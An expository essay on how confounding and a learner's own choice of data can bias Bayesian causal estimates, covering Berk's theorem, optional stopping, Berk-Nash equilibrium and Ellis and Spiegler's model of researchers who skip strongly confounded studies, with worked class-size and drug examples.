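# Why a learner who chooses when to gather data can end up with a biased causal estimate under confounding

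## Background: causal effects, confounding and learning by Bayes' rule

Causal inference uses data to estimate how strongly one thing affects another. A standard example in economics is the effect of class size on test scores. Suppose a researcher has the test results of several hundred pupils, and those in small classes did better than those in large ones. If a lottery had assigned the pupils to their classes, the researcher could attribute the difference to class size, allowing for chance. But usually there was no lottery. Parents choose neighbourhoods, head teachers move pupils between classes, and richer districts can afford more teachers. Any of these could produce better scores in small classes even if class size made no difference.

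A researcher who overlooks confounding becomes more confident in a wrong answer as she collects more data. If she also decides as she goes which data to collect or use, those decisions can change which wrong answer she reaches.

### Causal effects and confounders

A causal effect is usually defined as the difference between two potential outcomes. For a pupil, these could be the score she would get in a small class and the score she would get in a large one. The effect of the small class on her is the first score minus the second, and the average causal effect is the average of these differences over all pupils. Imbens (2022) explains in *Causality in Econometrics* that this makes causal inference a missing data problem, because each pupil sits in only one of the two classes and nobody observes her other score.

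Correlation concerns only the scores that pupils actually got. Class size and scores are correlated if knowing the size of a pupil's class helps to predict her score, whatever the reason. One possible reason is a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the Definition of a Confounder*, note that the literature has a clear formal definition of confounding but no agreed definition of a confounder, and that statisticians traditionally looked only for a variable associated with both exposure and outcome. The causal definition given above is stricter and makes the mechanism easier to see.

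In a made-up example with 800 pupils, family income is the confounder. Well-off families mostly get their children into small classes, while children from poorer families are mostly in large ones. In either kind of class, 80% of the children from well-off families and 40% of those from poorer families pass the test.

| | Small class | Large class | Gap in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off families | 240 of 300 pass (80%) | 80 of 100 pass (80%) | 0 points |
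| Poorer families | 40 of 100 pass (40%) | 120 of 300 pass (40%) | 0 points |
| All pupils | 280 of 400 pass (70%) | 200 of 400 pass (50%) | 20 points |

Class size has no effect on anyone in this table, yet the pass rate in small classes is 20 points higher. Spiegler (2023), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, sets out the two calculations that a learner might make in such a case. Write a = 1 for a small class and a = 0 for a large one, y = 1 for a pass, and x for family income. The raw comparison is

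p(y=1 | a=1) − p(y=1 | a=0) = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

The correct one compares like with like and then averages over the two income groups, each of which is half of the pupils:

Σₓ p(x) [p(y=1 | a=1, x) − p(y=1 | a=0, x)] = 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0.

With eight million pupils in the same proportions, the raw gap would still be 20 points. More data reduce sampling error but not the bias from confounding.

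A researcher can do the correct calculation only with a record of family income. The calculation also requires what Imbens calls unconfoundedness, which means that among pupils with the same recorded characteristics, the class a pupil is in must be independent of her potential outcomes. If parental ambition is also a confounder but the researcher has no record of it, the adjusted figure will be wrong too. Random assignment avoids this problem because a lottery breaks the link between class size and every confounder, recorded or not.

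### Learning by Bayes' rule

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before the data come in. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the learner's new probability for the hypothesis:

posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses).

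Suppose the learner knows that half of the pupils in large classes pass, and she considers only two hypotheses. Either small classes have no effect, so half of their pupils pass too, or they raise the pass rate by 20 points, to 70%. She gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. She then looks at ten pupils from small classes, of whom seven passed. The likelihood of that sequence of results is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022, if there is a 20-point effect, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010, if there is none. The equal priors cancel, so her posterior for the 20-point effect is about 69%. If pupils keep passing at a rate of seven in ten, her odds in favour of the effect will be about 3,700 to 1 after 100 pupils in total.

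Real questions have more than two possible answers, so the learner spreads her probability over a range of values. Her belief concentrates on a value if the probability she gives to any interval around it, however narrow, approaches one as observations accumulate. That value is her long-run estimate. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2025) uses a case in which it is easy to compute how fast the belief narrows. The learner's prior is a normal distribution, and each observation equals the effect plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. After one observation, a belief with standard deviation σ narrows to σ/√(σ² + 1). Starting from σ = 1, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 after 99 observations and to 0.01 after 9,999.

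That formula depends only on the number of observations. The posterior would narrow just as fast if every observation came from a confounded study, so a narrow posterior is no evidence that the learner has the right model.

### Identification

An obvious remedy is to put confounding on the list of hypotheses and let the data decide. The trouble is that the data may be unable to. Let s be the gap between small and large classes that a study reports, and suppose that

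s = β + θc + ε.

Here β is the true effect, c is the strength of the confounding, and ε is random noise with mean zero. The context θ is the share of the confounding that remains in the study, from 0 to 1. Ellis and Spiegler use this equation for an experiment on altruism, in which β is how generous the subjects are and c is how much they want to appear generous to an observer. The arithmetic is the same for class size.

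In the made-up table β is 0, c is 20 points and θ is 1, which gives an average gap of 20. But an effect of 10 with confounding of 10 also gives an average gap of 20, and so does an effect of 20 with no confounding. With unlimited data from such schools, the learner would find out that β and c add up to 20, but not how much each contributes. Bayes' rule can't separate these pairs because they all have the same likelihood whatever the data, so their probabilities relative to one another always stay the same as in her prior. Ellis and Spiegler point out that the same holds at any θ other than zero, since lowering β by 1 and raising c by 1/θ does not change the distribution of the data.

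Econometricians call an effect identified when unlimited data would determine its size. An identifying assumption is one that makes the effect identified. In this example, the identifying assumption is θ = 0, which means that assignment to classes was as good as random. The term θc then drops out, and the average of s is β.

An assumption can identify a causal effect without being true. For the schools in the table, assuming θ = 0 gives a definite answer of 20 points, but the assumption is false and the answer is wrong. The correct assumption, θ = 1, does not determine the effect. Ellis and Spiegler mention some practical attractions of identifying assumptions. They are simple to describe, and they spare researchers from having to agree on how pupils really came to be in their classes. They also make consensus easier, because under the assumption the evidence alone determines the long-run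 answer.

Research on actual class sizes shows how much can depend on the choice. The most direct approach is to assign pupils by lottery, as Tennessee's STAR experiment did with small and regular classes. Krueger (1997), in *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, estimated the gain in test scores at about 4 percentile points in a pupil's first year in a small class. In Israel, a limit of 40 pupils per class provides a substitute for a lottery, because a year group of 41 should be split into two small classes, while a year group of 39 may be taught as one large class. A researcher can use these jumps in class size to estimate its effect if she assumes that, after adjusting for the size of the year group, nothing else that affects scores jumps at the same points.

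In *Maimonides Rule Redux* (2017), Angrist, Lavy and colleagues applied this method to Israeli tests from 2002 to 2011 and estimated an effect of almost exactly zero, although the same method had shown substantial gains from smaller classes in data from 1991. They also found more schools than expected with enrolment just above the cut-offs, probably because head teachers wanted the extra class. This could have violated the assumption, so they recomputed enrolment from pupils' birthdays, which head teachers cannot adjust. The estimate stayed near zero.

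The wider literature mostly agrees with the later Israeli result. Opatrny, Havranek and colleagues (2023), in *Publication Bias and Model Uncertainty in Measuring the Effect of Class Size*, collected 1,767 estimates from 62 studies and found an effect of about zero under every approach except the STAR experiment. They think the most likely explanation is that the randomization in Tennessee failed. They infer this from other researchers' failure to reproduce the result, and they acknowledge the opposite interpretation, that STAR is the only evidence worth trusting. Both interpretations require a judgement about how pupils ended up in their classes, which cannot be made from test scores alone.

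### Wrong models and chosen data

A misspecified model is a set of hypotheses that does not contain the process that generates the data. If the ten pupils the learner looked at come from the schools in the table, her model is misspecified. Under both of her hypotheses, small and large classes have the same kind of pupils. In those schools, however, class size has no effect and small classes have richer pupils. Neither of her hypotheses describes this, and Bayes' rule can only move probability among the hypotheses she started with.

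Where such a learner ends up depends on which of her hypotheses fits best, and the measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If m is the actual distribution of the data and m′ the distribution under some hypothesis, then

D(m ‖ m′) = Σₛ m(s) ln[m(s)/m′(s)],

where the sum runs over all possible observations s. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For a test with two outcomes, an actual pass rate of 70% and a hypothesis of 50%, it is

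0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.236 − 0.153 ≈ 0.082.

Exchanging the two rates changes the result slightly, to 0.087. The original result, about 0.082, is the average amount by which each new pupil raises the logarithm of the odds favouring the correct rate over the hypothesis. Over 100 pupils the logarithm rises by about 8.2, which corresponds to the odds of roughly 3,700 to 1 that the learner had reached earlier.

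KL divergence also determines where the learner's belief settles when no hypothesis has the right pass rate. If she had considered only 50% and 80%, the divergences would be 0.082 and 0.028, and her belief would concentrate on 80%. Ellis and Spiegler rely on Robert Berk's general result from 1966 that, in the long run, a Bayesian with a misspecified model rules out every value that does not minimize the divergence from the actual distribution.

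For the schools in the table, the hypothesis of a 20-point effect has a divergence of exactly zero. It predicts the pass rate in small classes perfectly but is wrong about the causal effect. A good fit therefore gives little assurance that a causal hypothesis is correct.

So far we have taken the data as given, but often the learner's own beliefs or choices determine which observations she makes or uses. This is called endogenous data collection. For instance, Ellis and Spiegler's researcher skips studies in which she judges the confounding too strong. Similarly, a head teacher who has become convinced that small classes work may stop running large ones, and so lose the comparison that could have changed her mind. Her situation is close to what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium.

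Ellis and Spiegler describe the standard expectation that a Bayesian researcher will eventually learn the truth, or part of it, if her evidence bears on the question and her prior gives the truth some chance. A learner who leaves out a confounder violates the second condition before she sees any data, and choosing her data may interfere with the first. If she does both and becomes certain of a wrong effect, the lasting bias could come from the missing confounder, the choice of data, or some interaction between them, and we can't tell which from her final estimate.

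## What the choice of data does under a correct model and under a wrong one

Suppose a doctor gives a new drug to her next patient only if it helped the last one. Her records will be unusual, but if her model is correct, they won't by themselves distort her belief about the drug, because the way she chose her patients drops out of Bayes' rule. The main danger is that she stops too early and never learns how good the drug is. If her model is misspecified, her choices still drop out of Bayes' rule, but they can change her long-run estimate.

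### Why the decision to sample cancels

Suppose that the doctor decides before each patient whether to use the drug, and that she bases the decision only on the results she has seen so far. For any hypothesis H about the drug, the probability of her whole record is

P(record | H) = [product over t of P(decisionₜ | earlier record)] × [product over t of P(resultₜ | decisionₜ, H)].

The doctor does not know whether H is true, so its truth can affect her decisions only through results already in the record. The first bracket is therefore the same under every hypothesis, and it cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule.

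Let r be the drug's success rate, and suppose she uses the drug again with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. A success followed by a failure then has probability r × 0.9 × (1 − r). If she had committed in advance to treating two patients, the probability would have been r(1 − r). The factor of 0.9 does not depend on r, so her posterior is the same either way.

This helps when outsiders don't know how a company decides to end its experiments. In *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments*, Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026) study 61 online experiments by the fashion retailer ASOS, which used an undisclosed stopping rule that depended on the results. They show that such a rule contributes only a factor to the likelihood that does not involve the effect, so the posterior is the same as if ASOS had fixed the sample sizes in advance. The proof in *Bernstein-von Mises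 for Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) uses the same argument for regressions in which the experimenter may choose each new x by any rule based on the earlier data.

Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, give two conditions that together guarantee the cancellation. First, the new result must not depend on the earlier record, given the current decision and the true parameter. Second, the decision must not depend on the parameter, given the earlier record. The second condition fails when the decision uses information about the parameter that is missing from the record. In their example, a researcher collects all her results first, finds where the running average was highest, and throws away everything after that point.

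In a version with two patients, the researcher keeps only the first result if the running average is equally high after each patient. A record of a single failure then means that the drug failed both times, which has probability (1 − r)². A reader who ignores how the record was chosen will use 1 − r instead. If he starts from a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, his posterior mean will be 1/3 when it should be 1/4.

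A similar problem can arise when one person collects the data and another analyses them. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) describes an analyst who suspects that the experimenter chose her stopping rule after seeing a pilot study. The choice of rule is then evidence about the effect, which a Bayesian analyst should take into account.

### Biased averages and unbiased beliefs

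Even when the decision cancels from Bayes' rule, it can distort simpler calculations. Suppose the doctor tries the drug once and tries it again only if the first attempt succeeds. Three records are possible. The table gives the probability of each if the true success rate is 1/2, and also the average probability of each over all possible success rates, under a uniform prior.

| Record | Probability if r = 1/2 | Share of successes | Probability under the uniform prior | Posterior mean of r |
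|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Success, failure | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Success, success | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

With a true rate of 1/2, the expected share of successes is

1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.375.

The average is too low on expectation because of an asymmetry that *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) describes for a large class of sampling rules. The doctor goes on sampling after a lucky start, so later results tend to pull the average back towards the truth, but she stops after an unlucky start, which leaves the average low. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that the bias equals minus the covariance between the sample mean and the number of trials, divided by the expected number of trials. Here that is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125. Other rules can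 bias the average upwards. If the doctor instead treated patients until the first success, the expected share of successes would be about 0.69.

The bias disappears if we pool the patients. Of 1,000 doctors who follow the original rule, about 500 stop after one failure, 250 see a success and then a failure, and 250 see two successes. Together they have 750 successes in 1,500 treatments, or half. The 0.375 comes from giving every doctor's average the same weight, although some treated one patient and others two.

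Now take the average of the posterior means, using the probabilities under the uniform prior:

1/2 × 1/3 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

This has to be the prior mean, because if the doctor could predict that the data would raise her estimate on average, she should already have raised it.

The expected share of 0.375 is an average over records for a drug whose rate is 1/2, while the average posterior mean of 1/2 also covers all the other rates the drug might have, weighted by the doctor's prior. For a drug with a rate of 1/2, her posterior mean averages 23/48, or about 0.48, which is slightly too low. It averages 0.35 for a drug with a rate of 0.1 and 0.69 for one with a rate of 0.9. These errors cancel only when averaged over the whole prior. If she keeps sampling, the posterior mean and the share of successes both converge to the true rate.

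### Incomplete learning

But she may stop sampling. Suppose the doctor also has an old drug that she knows works half the time. The new drug works 80% of the time, but she starts with a uniform prior on its success rate. She gives each patient the drug with the higher expected success rate, choosing the new one if they are tied. After s successes and f failures, her posterior mean for the new drug is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which drops below one half as soon as failures outnumber successes. She then switches to the old drug and never tries the new one again, because the old drug's results give her no information about the new one.

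The probability that failures ever outnumber successes is (1 − r)/r, by a standard result on random walks. With r = 0.8 it is 1/4, so one doctor in four gives up the better drug for good. Such a doctor updates correctly. If the first treatment with the new drug fails, she still assigns a posterior probability of 25% to its being better than the old one. But she considers only the next patient, whose expected chance of success would be lower with the new drug.

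Economists encountered this problem in the theory of pricing. In 1974 Michael Rothschild studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and must learn from her own sales. He modeled her choice of price as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which each option has an unknown average reward and one learns about an option only by choosing it. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts that Andrew McLennan later found that learning can remain incomplete even if the seller can set any price within a continuous range.

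A forward-looking doctor would value what she learns for the sake of later patients and would give the new drug more chances, but this may not solve the problem. In 2000 Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai generalized Rothschild's result for two options, proving that optimal learning is incomplete in the bandit problem with discounting, where later rewards count for less. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) quotes their theorem and adds that it depends on the discounting, since the corresponding optimal rule would lead to complete learning if all future patients counted equally.

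In these cases the learner's belief still settles. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, restates a theorem that David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer proved in 1988. If a Bayesian's model is correct, her beliefs converge for all true parameters except a set to which her prior gives probability zero. The theorem does not guarantee that they converge to the truth. For example, the doctor who stopped after one failure has a belief that will never change again but is still spread over all success rates from 0 to 1.

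### The dispute over optional stopping

Optional stopping means looking at the results so far and then deciding whether to collect more data. In classical significance testing it raises the rate of false positives, because a researcher who looks often enough will eventually see a significant result by chance. Statisticians disagree about whether it should worry Bayesians.

Those who see no problem rely on the cancellation. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the idea to George Barnard's work in the 1940s and states it generally: the posterior odds depend on the data and not on the stopping rule. According to *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015), even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if the researcher judges significance by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses.

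The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported this view in 2014 with simulations that de Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeat in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. Half of the 40,000 simulated experiments have a true mean of zero, and the other half have means drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each experiment continues until the posterior odds reach 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until it has 25 observations. The final odds match how often each hypothesis is true. For example, among experiments that end with odds of 3.5 to 1 for a zero mean, the mean is zero about 3.5 times as often as not.

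De Heide and Grünwald accept this result but doubt that it covers ordinary practice. The simulation draws true effects from the researcher's prior, but most researchers use a default prior that they choose for convenience and do not really believe. One popular default for an unknown success rate treats rates within 0.01 of either 0 or 1 as ten times as probable as rates between 0.49 and 0.51. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use it whether they would bet accordingly, and most refused. When the two authors fix the true effect at a plausible value instead of drawing it from the prior, the posterior odds are a little off with a fixed sample size and much further off with optional stopping.

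Some default priors also depend on the design of the experiment. De Heide and Grünwald describe a fertilizer trial in which the researcher starts with 20 pots and then adds three. A common prior for the fertilizer's effect depends on the doses in the pots, so adding the three pots changes the prior. The decision to continue then affects the posterior through the prior, so the cancellation no longer protects the researcher.

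Kristensen and Parner have a different objection, which is that an investigator's decision to keep collecting data can itself be evidence about the effect. In their simulation, two investigators collect the same ten observations, with a mean of 0.88. Investigator A had always planned to collect ten. Investigator B would have stopped after five if their mean had exceeded 1, but it was only 0.77. With the same prior for the effect, both arrive at a posterior mean of 0.89. Kristensen and Parner then assume that investigators tend to set the threshold about half a unit below the true effect, and they average over the thresholds B might have used. B's decision to continue now suggests that the threshold was above 0.77 and the effect above roughly 1.27. Her posterior mean rises to 1.62, closer to the true effect of 2, while A's stays at 0.89.

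A and B disagree only because of the assumed link between threshold and effect. If B knew something about the effect when she set her threshold, her prior should have included that knowledge from the start and so differed from A's. The statistician Stephen Senn had already made a similar point about this example.

Stopping rules can also matter to people whose policy for acting on evidence may influence which rules others adopt, as *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) discusses. A regulator in that position might reasonably treat stopping rules differently, even if which rule was used makes no difference to what she should believe.

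A learner who believes her prior and has the truth among her hypotheses may remain ignorant, but there is a limit on how badly her own choices can mislead her. If H is a false hypothesis and T is the true one, the likelihood ratio P(record | H)/P(record | T) averages at most 1 over the records that T produces, because the sum of P(record | T) × P(record | H)/P(record | T) over all possible records is the sum of P(record | H). By an inequality that de Heide and Grünwald also use, the ratio therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however she chooses her data and however long she continues.

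### Berk's theorem

A learner can drop her sampling decisions from Bayes' rule even when her model is misspecified. But the limit just described does not apply to her, because the truth is not among her hypotheses.

By Berk's theorem, her belief goes to the hypotheses with the least KL divergence from the data. To see why, take two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, which give an observation s the probabilities m₁(s) and m₂(s), and let m(s) be its actual probability. After n independent observations, Bayes' rule gives

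(1/n) ln(posterior odds of H₁ over H₂) = (1/n) ln(prior odds) + (1/n) Σᵢ ln[m₁(sᵢ)/m₂(sᵢ)].

The prior odds are a fixed number, so their term shrinks to zero as n grows. Each term in the sum is equal to ln[m(sᵢ)/m₂(sᵢ)] − ln[m(sᵢ)/m₁(sᵢ)]. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms converges to their expected value, which is

D(m ‖ m₂) − D(m ‖ m₁).

If H₁ has the smaller KL divergence, this number is positive and the odds on H₁ grow exponentially with n.

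For the learner who considered only pass rates of 50% and 80%, the two divergences differ by 0.054, so each pupil adds 0.054 on average to the log odds in favour of 80%. If the odds start even, they reach about 220 to 1 after 100 pupils. The same argument applies to a whole range of hypotheses.

If two hypotheses tie for the least divergence, the theorem does not determine which one the learner will favour. Suppose that half of a shop's customers buy, and the owner considers only the rates 3/8 and 5/8, starting with even odds. Each purchase multiplies her odds on 5/8 by 5/3, and each refusal divides them by 5/3. When purchases are ten ahead of refusals, the odds are about 165 to 1 in favour of 5/8. But the lead rises and falls like the lead of heads over tails in fair coin tosses, so refusals will eventually be ten ahead. She will keep swinging between near-certainty that the rate is 5/8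 and near-certainty that it is 3/8.

### Why the best fit depends on where one samples

In Berk's setting, the data come from a single source that the learner does not control. Suppose instead that she can choose the x at which she observes y. The true relationship is y = x² plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. She believes that y = bx plus the same noise, and she wants to know b.

For two normal distributions with this standard deviation, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between their means. The hypothesis b therefore has a divergence of ½(x² − bx)² at any given x. If she takes a share w of her observations at x = 2 and the rest at x = 1, the average divergence is

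½[(1 − w)(1 − b)² + w(4 − 2b)²].

Minimizing this is the same as fitting the line by least squares. The solution is

b = (1 + 7w)/(1 + 3w).

| Share of observations at x = 2 | Long-run estimate of b | Predicted y at x = 1 (truth: 1) | Predicted y at x = 2 (truth: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With half of the observations at each point, the estimate is 1.8 rather than 1.5. A change in b moves the prediction at x = 2 twice as far as the prediction at x = 1, so the observations at x = 2 have more influence on the fit.

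If the learner samples at only one point, her model fits that point perfectly, but its prediction for the other is badly wrong. If she samples at both, her estimate of b fits neither. With unlimited data, she becomes certain of her estimate in every row.

A learner who believed that y = bx² would find b = 1 in every row. The correct value has a divergence of zero at each x, so no weighting of the points can make another value fit better. For the learner with the straight line, the choice of sample determines whether the estimate is 1 or 2, but only because her model is wrong. The same applies to Ellis and Spiegler's researcher, who affects how much confounding ends up in her estimate by using only studies with little apparent confounding.

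### Berk-Nash equilibrium

So far the share w has been fixed, but it usually depends on what the learner believes, because she samples where she expects to do well. Let x be a dose of one or two units and y the benefit, and suppose the second unit costs 1.5. She thinks the second unit adds b to the benefit, so she takes it if b is above 1.5. It actually adds 3, so it is always worth taking.

Her estimate converges to 1 if she always takes one unit and to 2 if she always takes two, and in either case the data she gathers give her no reason to switch. In a third, balanced case, she takes two units 20% of the time, her best-fitting b is exactly 1.5, and she is indifferent between the two doses.

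These three cases are Berk-Nash equilibria, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced in a paper that appeared in its final form in 2016. Write σ(x) for the share of the time that the learner chooses x, m(· | x) for the actual distribution of outcomes, and m_h(· | x) for the distribution under a hypothesis h. The divergence of h, weighted by her own choices, is

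K(σ, h) = Σₓ σ(x) D(m(· | x) ‖ m_h(· | x)).

The shares σ are a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the learner can hold a belief that gives probability one to the hypotheses that minimize K(σ, h), and every x she chooses with positive probability maximizes her expected payoff under that belief. A Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs about the consequences of each choice. Esponda and Pouzo show that the two concepts coincide if the model is correct and the equilibrium data allow only one view of the consequences of each available choice. If the model is correct but the data don't settle the consequences of some choices, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium.

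The learner who always takes one unit is wrong only about a dose she never tries. One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows that trying every option forever may not correct a learner's beliefs. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at a price of 2, and 2 units at a price of 10. She believes that demand falls along a straight line, with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two average sales figures has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, both outside the ranges she considers possible.

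If the seller always charges 10, every line that fits her sales implies that 2 would earn more, and if she always charges 2, the best-fitting line implies that 10 would earn more. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. Her best-fitting line then has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 10/3, and it predicts revenue of about 66.7 at either price. Actual revenue averages 68 at a price of 2 and 20 at a price of 10. She charges 10 infinitely often, earning 48 less on average each time, and never finds a better line because her model does not contain one.

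A wrong model can still lead to the right choice. Esponda and Pouzo also consider a taxpayer who faces a progressive tax but believes the marginal rate is constant. If she fits a straight line with an intercept to her tax bills, its slope equals the average marginal rate around her income, and she chooses the right amount of work. If she instead believes tax is proportional to income, she mistakes her average rate for her marginal rate and works too much.

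### Whether behaviour converges

An equilibrium is a resting point, and a learner may never reach one. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many players, choices and outcomes. For a version of the game with small random shocks to payoffs, they also prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium, but they do not show that it converges.

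Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, drop the random shocks and obtain a stricter condition. If a learner eventually settles on one action, that action must be a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium, which roughly means it is optimal under every best-fitting outcome distribution. This holds however patient she is. The reason is that her belief swings, as the shop owner's does. If several distributions fit equally well, her belief will at some point come close to each of them by chance, and she will abandon any action that is unattractive under one of them.

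They illustrate this with another monopolist, who can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but she believes they are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy, while her two hypotheses predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they fit equally badly. A price of 5 is optimal only under the higher range. After a run of refusals she becomes convinced of the lower range and cuts the price to 4. At that price the higher range predicts the share of buyers exactly, so she comes to believe in it again and goes back to 5. Her price never settles, although charging 5 is the only Berk-Nash equilibrium.

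Fudenberg and colleagues also show that if an action is the single best choice under every belief that puts all its weight on the best-fitting distributions, a learner who starts close enough to those distributions will settle on it with probability arbitrarily close to one. No other actions have this property. It is harder to establish what happens when a learner starts elsewhere, but they prove that a learner who thinks her actions do not affect outcomes has a positive chance of settling on any such action, whatever full-support prior she starts from.

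Their example is a seller who can produce one or two units and wrongly believes that her competitor does not react to her choice. He produces 5/3 units on average when she produces one, and 4/3 when she produces two. Her profit is her output multiplied by the difference between 4.5 and total output. If she produces one unit, she earns 1.83 on average and calculates that two would bring only 1.67, because she assumes that the competitor would still produce 5/3. Two units would actually bring 2.33. She may settle on either output, and chance in the early periods can decide which.

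The result does not extend to all learners. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a central bank for which a wrong model and incomplete learning can occur together. The bank has the wrong model of economic booms and also fears that fixing its exchange rate would provoke speculative attacks. If that fear is strong enough at the start, the bank never fixes the rate and so never discovers that attacks would be rare.

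In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019, published 2021), Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto study the share of time the learner has spent on each action. They prove that after many periods her belief concentrates on hypotheses that come close to minimizing K for the shares up to that point, even if the shares are still changing. Her belief determines her next action, which slightly changes the shares. They can therefore follow the shares alone, using a kind of differential equation.

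In the dose example, if she has taken two units less than 20% of the time, her estimate is below 1.5, so she takes one unit and the share of two-unit doses falls further. Above 20%, the opposite happens. The balanced case is therefore unstable, and the estimate moves towards 1 or 2, which are both stable beliefs. For models with a single parameter on an interval, Esponda and colleagues show that the belief converges with probability one if each set of shares has a unique best fit and there are finitely many equilibrium values.

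The learner's belief can converge even when her actions do not. In one example, an outcome occurs with probability 3/4 under one action and 1/4 under another, but the learner thinks that her action makes no difference. She prefers the first action when she thinks the outcome is unlikely and the second when she thinks it is likely. She switches between them forever, but in the long run she spends half her time on each and believes that the outcome has probability 1/2. With three actions and more than one parameter, even the shares of time spent on each action can cycle forever.

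*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) makes some of these predictions more exact for Thompson sampling, in which a learner draws one hypothesis at random from her posterior and acts as if it were true. In a case with two self-confirming actions, the process ends at one of two Berk-Nash equilibria, and the paper derives the probability of each.

Jin asks what happens when infinitely many hypotheses fit equally well. In his main example, a worker attributes her poor results to her ability q and her circumstances k, both between 0 and 1. The divergence is ½q²[(k − k₀)² + (q − k)²], where k₀ is a constant between 0 and 1. It is zero if she has no ability (q = 0), whatever her circumstances, and also if q and k both equal k₀.

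After n observations, the hypotheses that remain plausible are roughly those with divergence below 1/n. Around q = 0 they form a strip whose width shrinks like 1/√n, and around the single point they form a patch whose area shrinks faster, like 1/n. The odds in favour of no ability therefore grow roughly like √n, and she ends up blaming herself. This happens even though hypotheses with the same likelihood keep their relative probabilities, as in the class-size example, because her belief also covers hypotheses that fit almost as well, and more of these lie near q = 0 than near the single point.

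If the learner also acts on her belief, each action may lead her to an explanation that makes another action look better. Jin shows that her choices can then cycle forever, even if her model is correct. This can happen only for true parameters that her prior gives probability zero, so it does not conflict with Easley and Kiefer's theorem.

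## A researcher who uses only studies with little apparent confounding

Choosing data can also reduce the bias from a wrong model. Ellis and Spiegler's researcher skips the most confounded studies, a choice most scientists would approve of. This brings her long-run estimate closer to the truth, but it remains biased, and she still becomes certain of it.

The paper dates from February 2024, and the latest version seems to be from January 2025. Andrew Ellis's RePEc page, which includes his work from 2026, lists no later revision.

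### How the researcher treats each study

Opportunities for research arrive one at a time, each with its own context θ, drawn independently of the others. The researcher goes through the same steps every time:

1. She sees θ, the share of the confounding that remains in the study, but does not know its strength c.
2. Using her current beliefs, she works out how the study's variables would be distributed given the actual θ, and how they would be distributed if θ were 0. She then computes the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second.
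3. If the divergence exceeds her tolerance K, she skips the study and her beliefs stay the same. Otherwise she uses it.
4. If she uses the study, she observes its result s and updates by Bayes' rule as if θ were exactly 0. Her new belief about β and c is proportional to her old belief multiplied by p(s | β, c, θ = 0).

In the examples below, the divergence increases with θ, so the researcher uses a study if its θ is at most a plausibility threshold θ̄.

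Step 2 covers unobserved variables as well as observed ones. Ellis and Spiegler have in mind how economists discuss each other's work, for example when they ask whether an instrument might be correlated with an unmeasured confounder. The researcher can't see the confounder, but she can use θ and her beliefs to calculate how closely it should be related to the supposed cause.

She can also represent a whole research community, in which referees and seminar audiences decide which studies to take seriously. Ellis and Spiegler have the impression that economists argue about an identifying assumption when they decide whether to accept a study, but rarely do so when they cite it later. Ellis and Spiegler do not derive K from the costs and benefits of research. A community that follows this rule knowingly distorts its own beliefs, and they find it unclear how to model the costs and benefits of that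 distortion.

The researcher decides whether to use a study before she sees its result, so she cannot favour studies whose findings she likes. Stevenson and Fischman (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that published estimates in economics tend to be too large and reported with too much confidence, and blame econometric theory for assuming that researchers apply their methods mechanically. The researcher in this model applies her method mechanically and still becomes certain of a wrong answer.

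### The doubt she leaves out

A strict Bayesian would object to steps 3 and 4. She would use every informative study and carry her doubts about confounding into her posterior.

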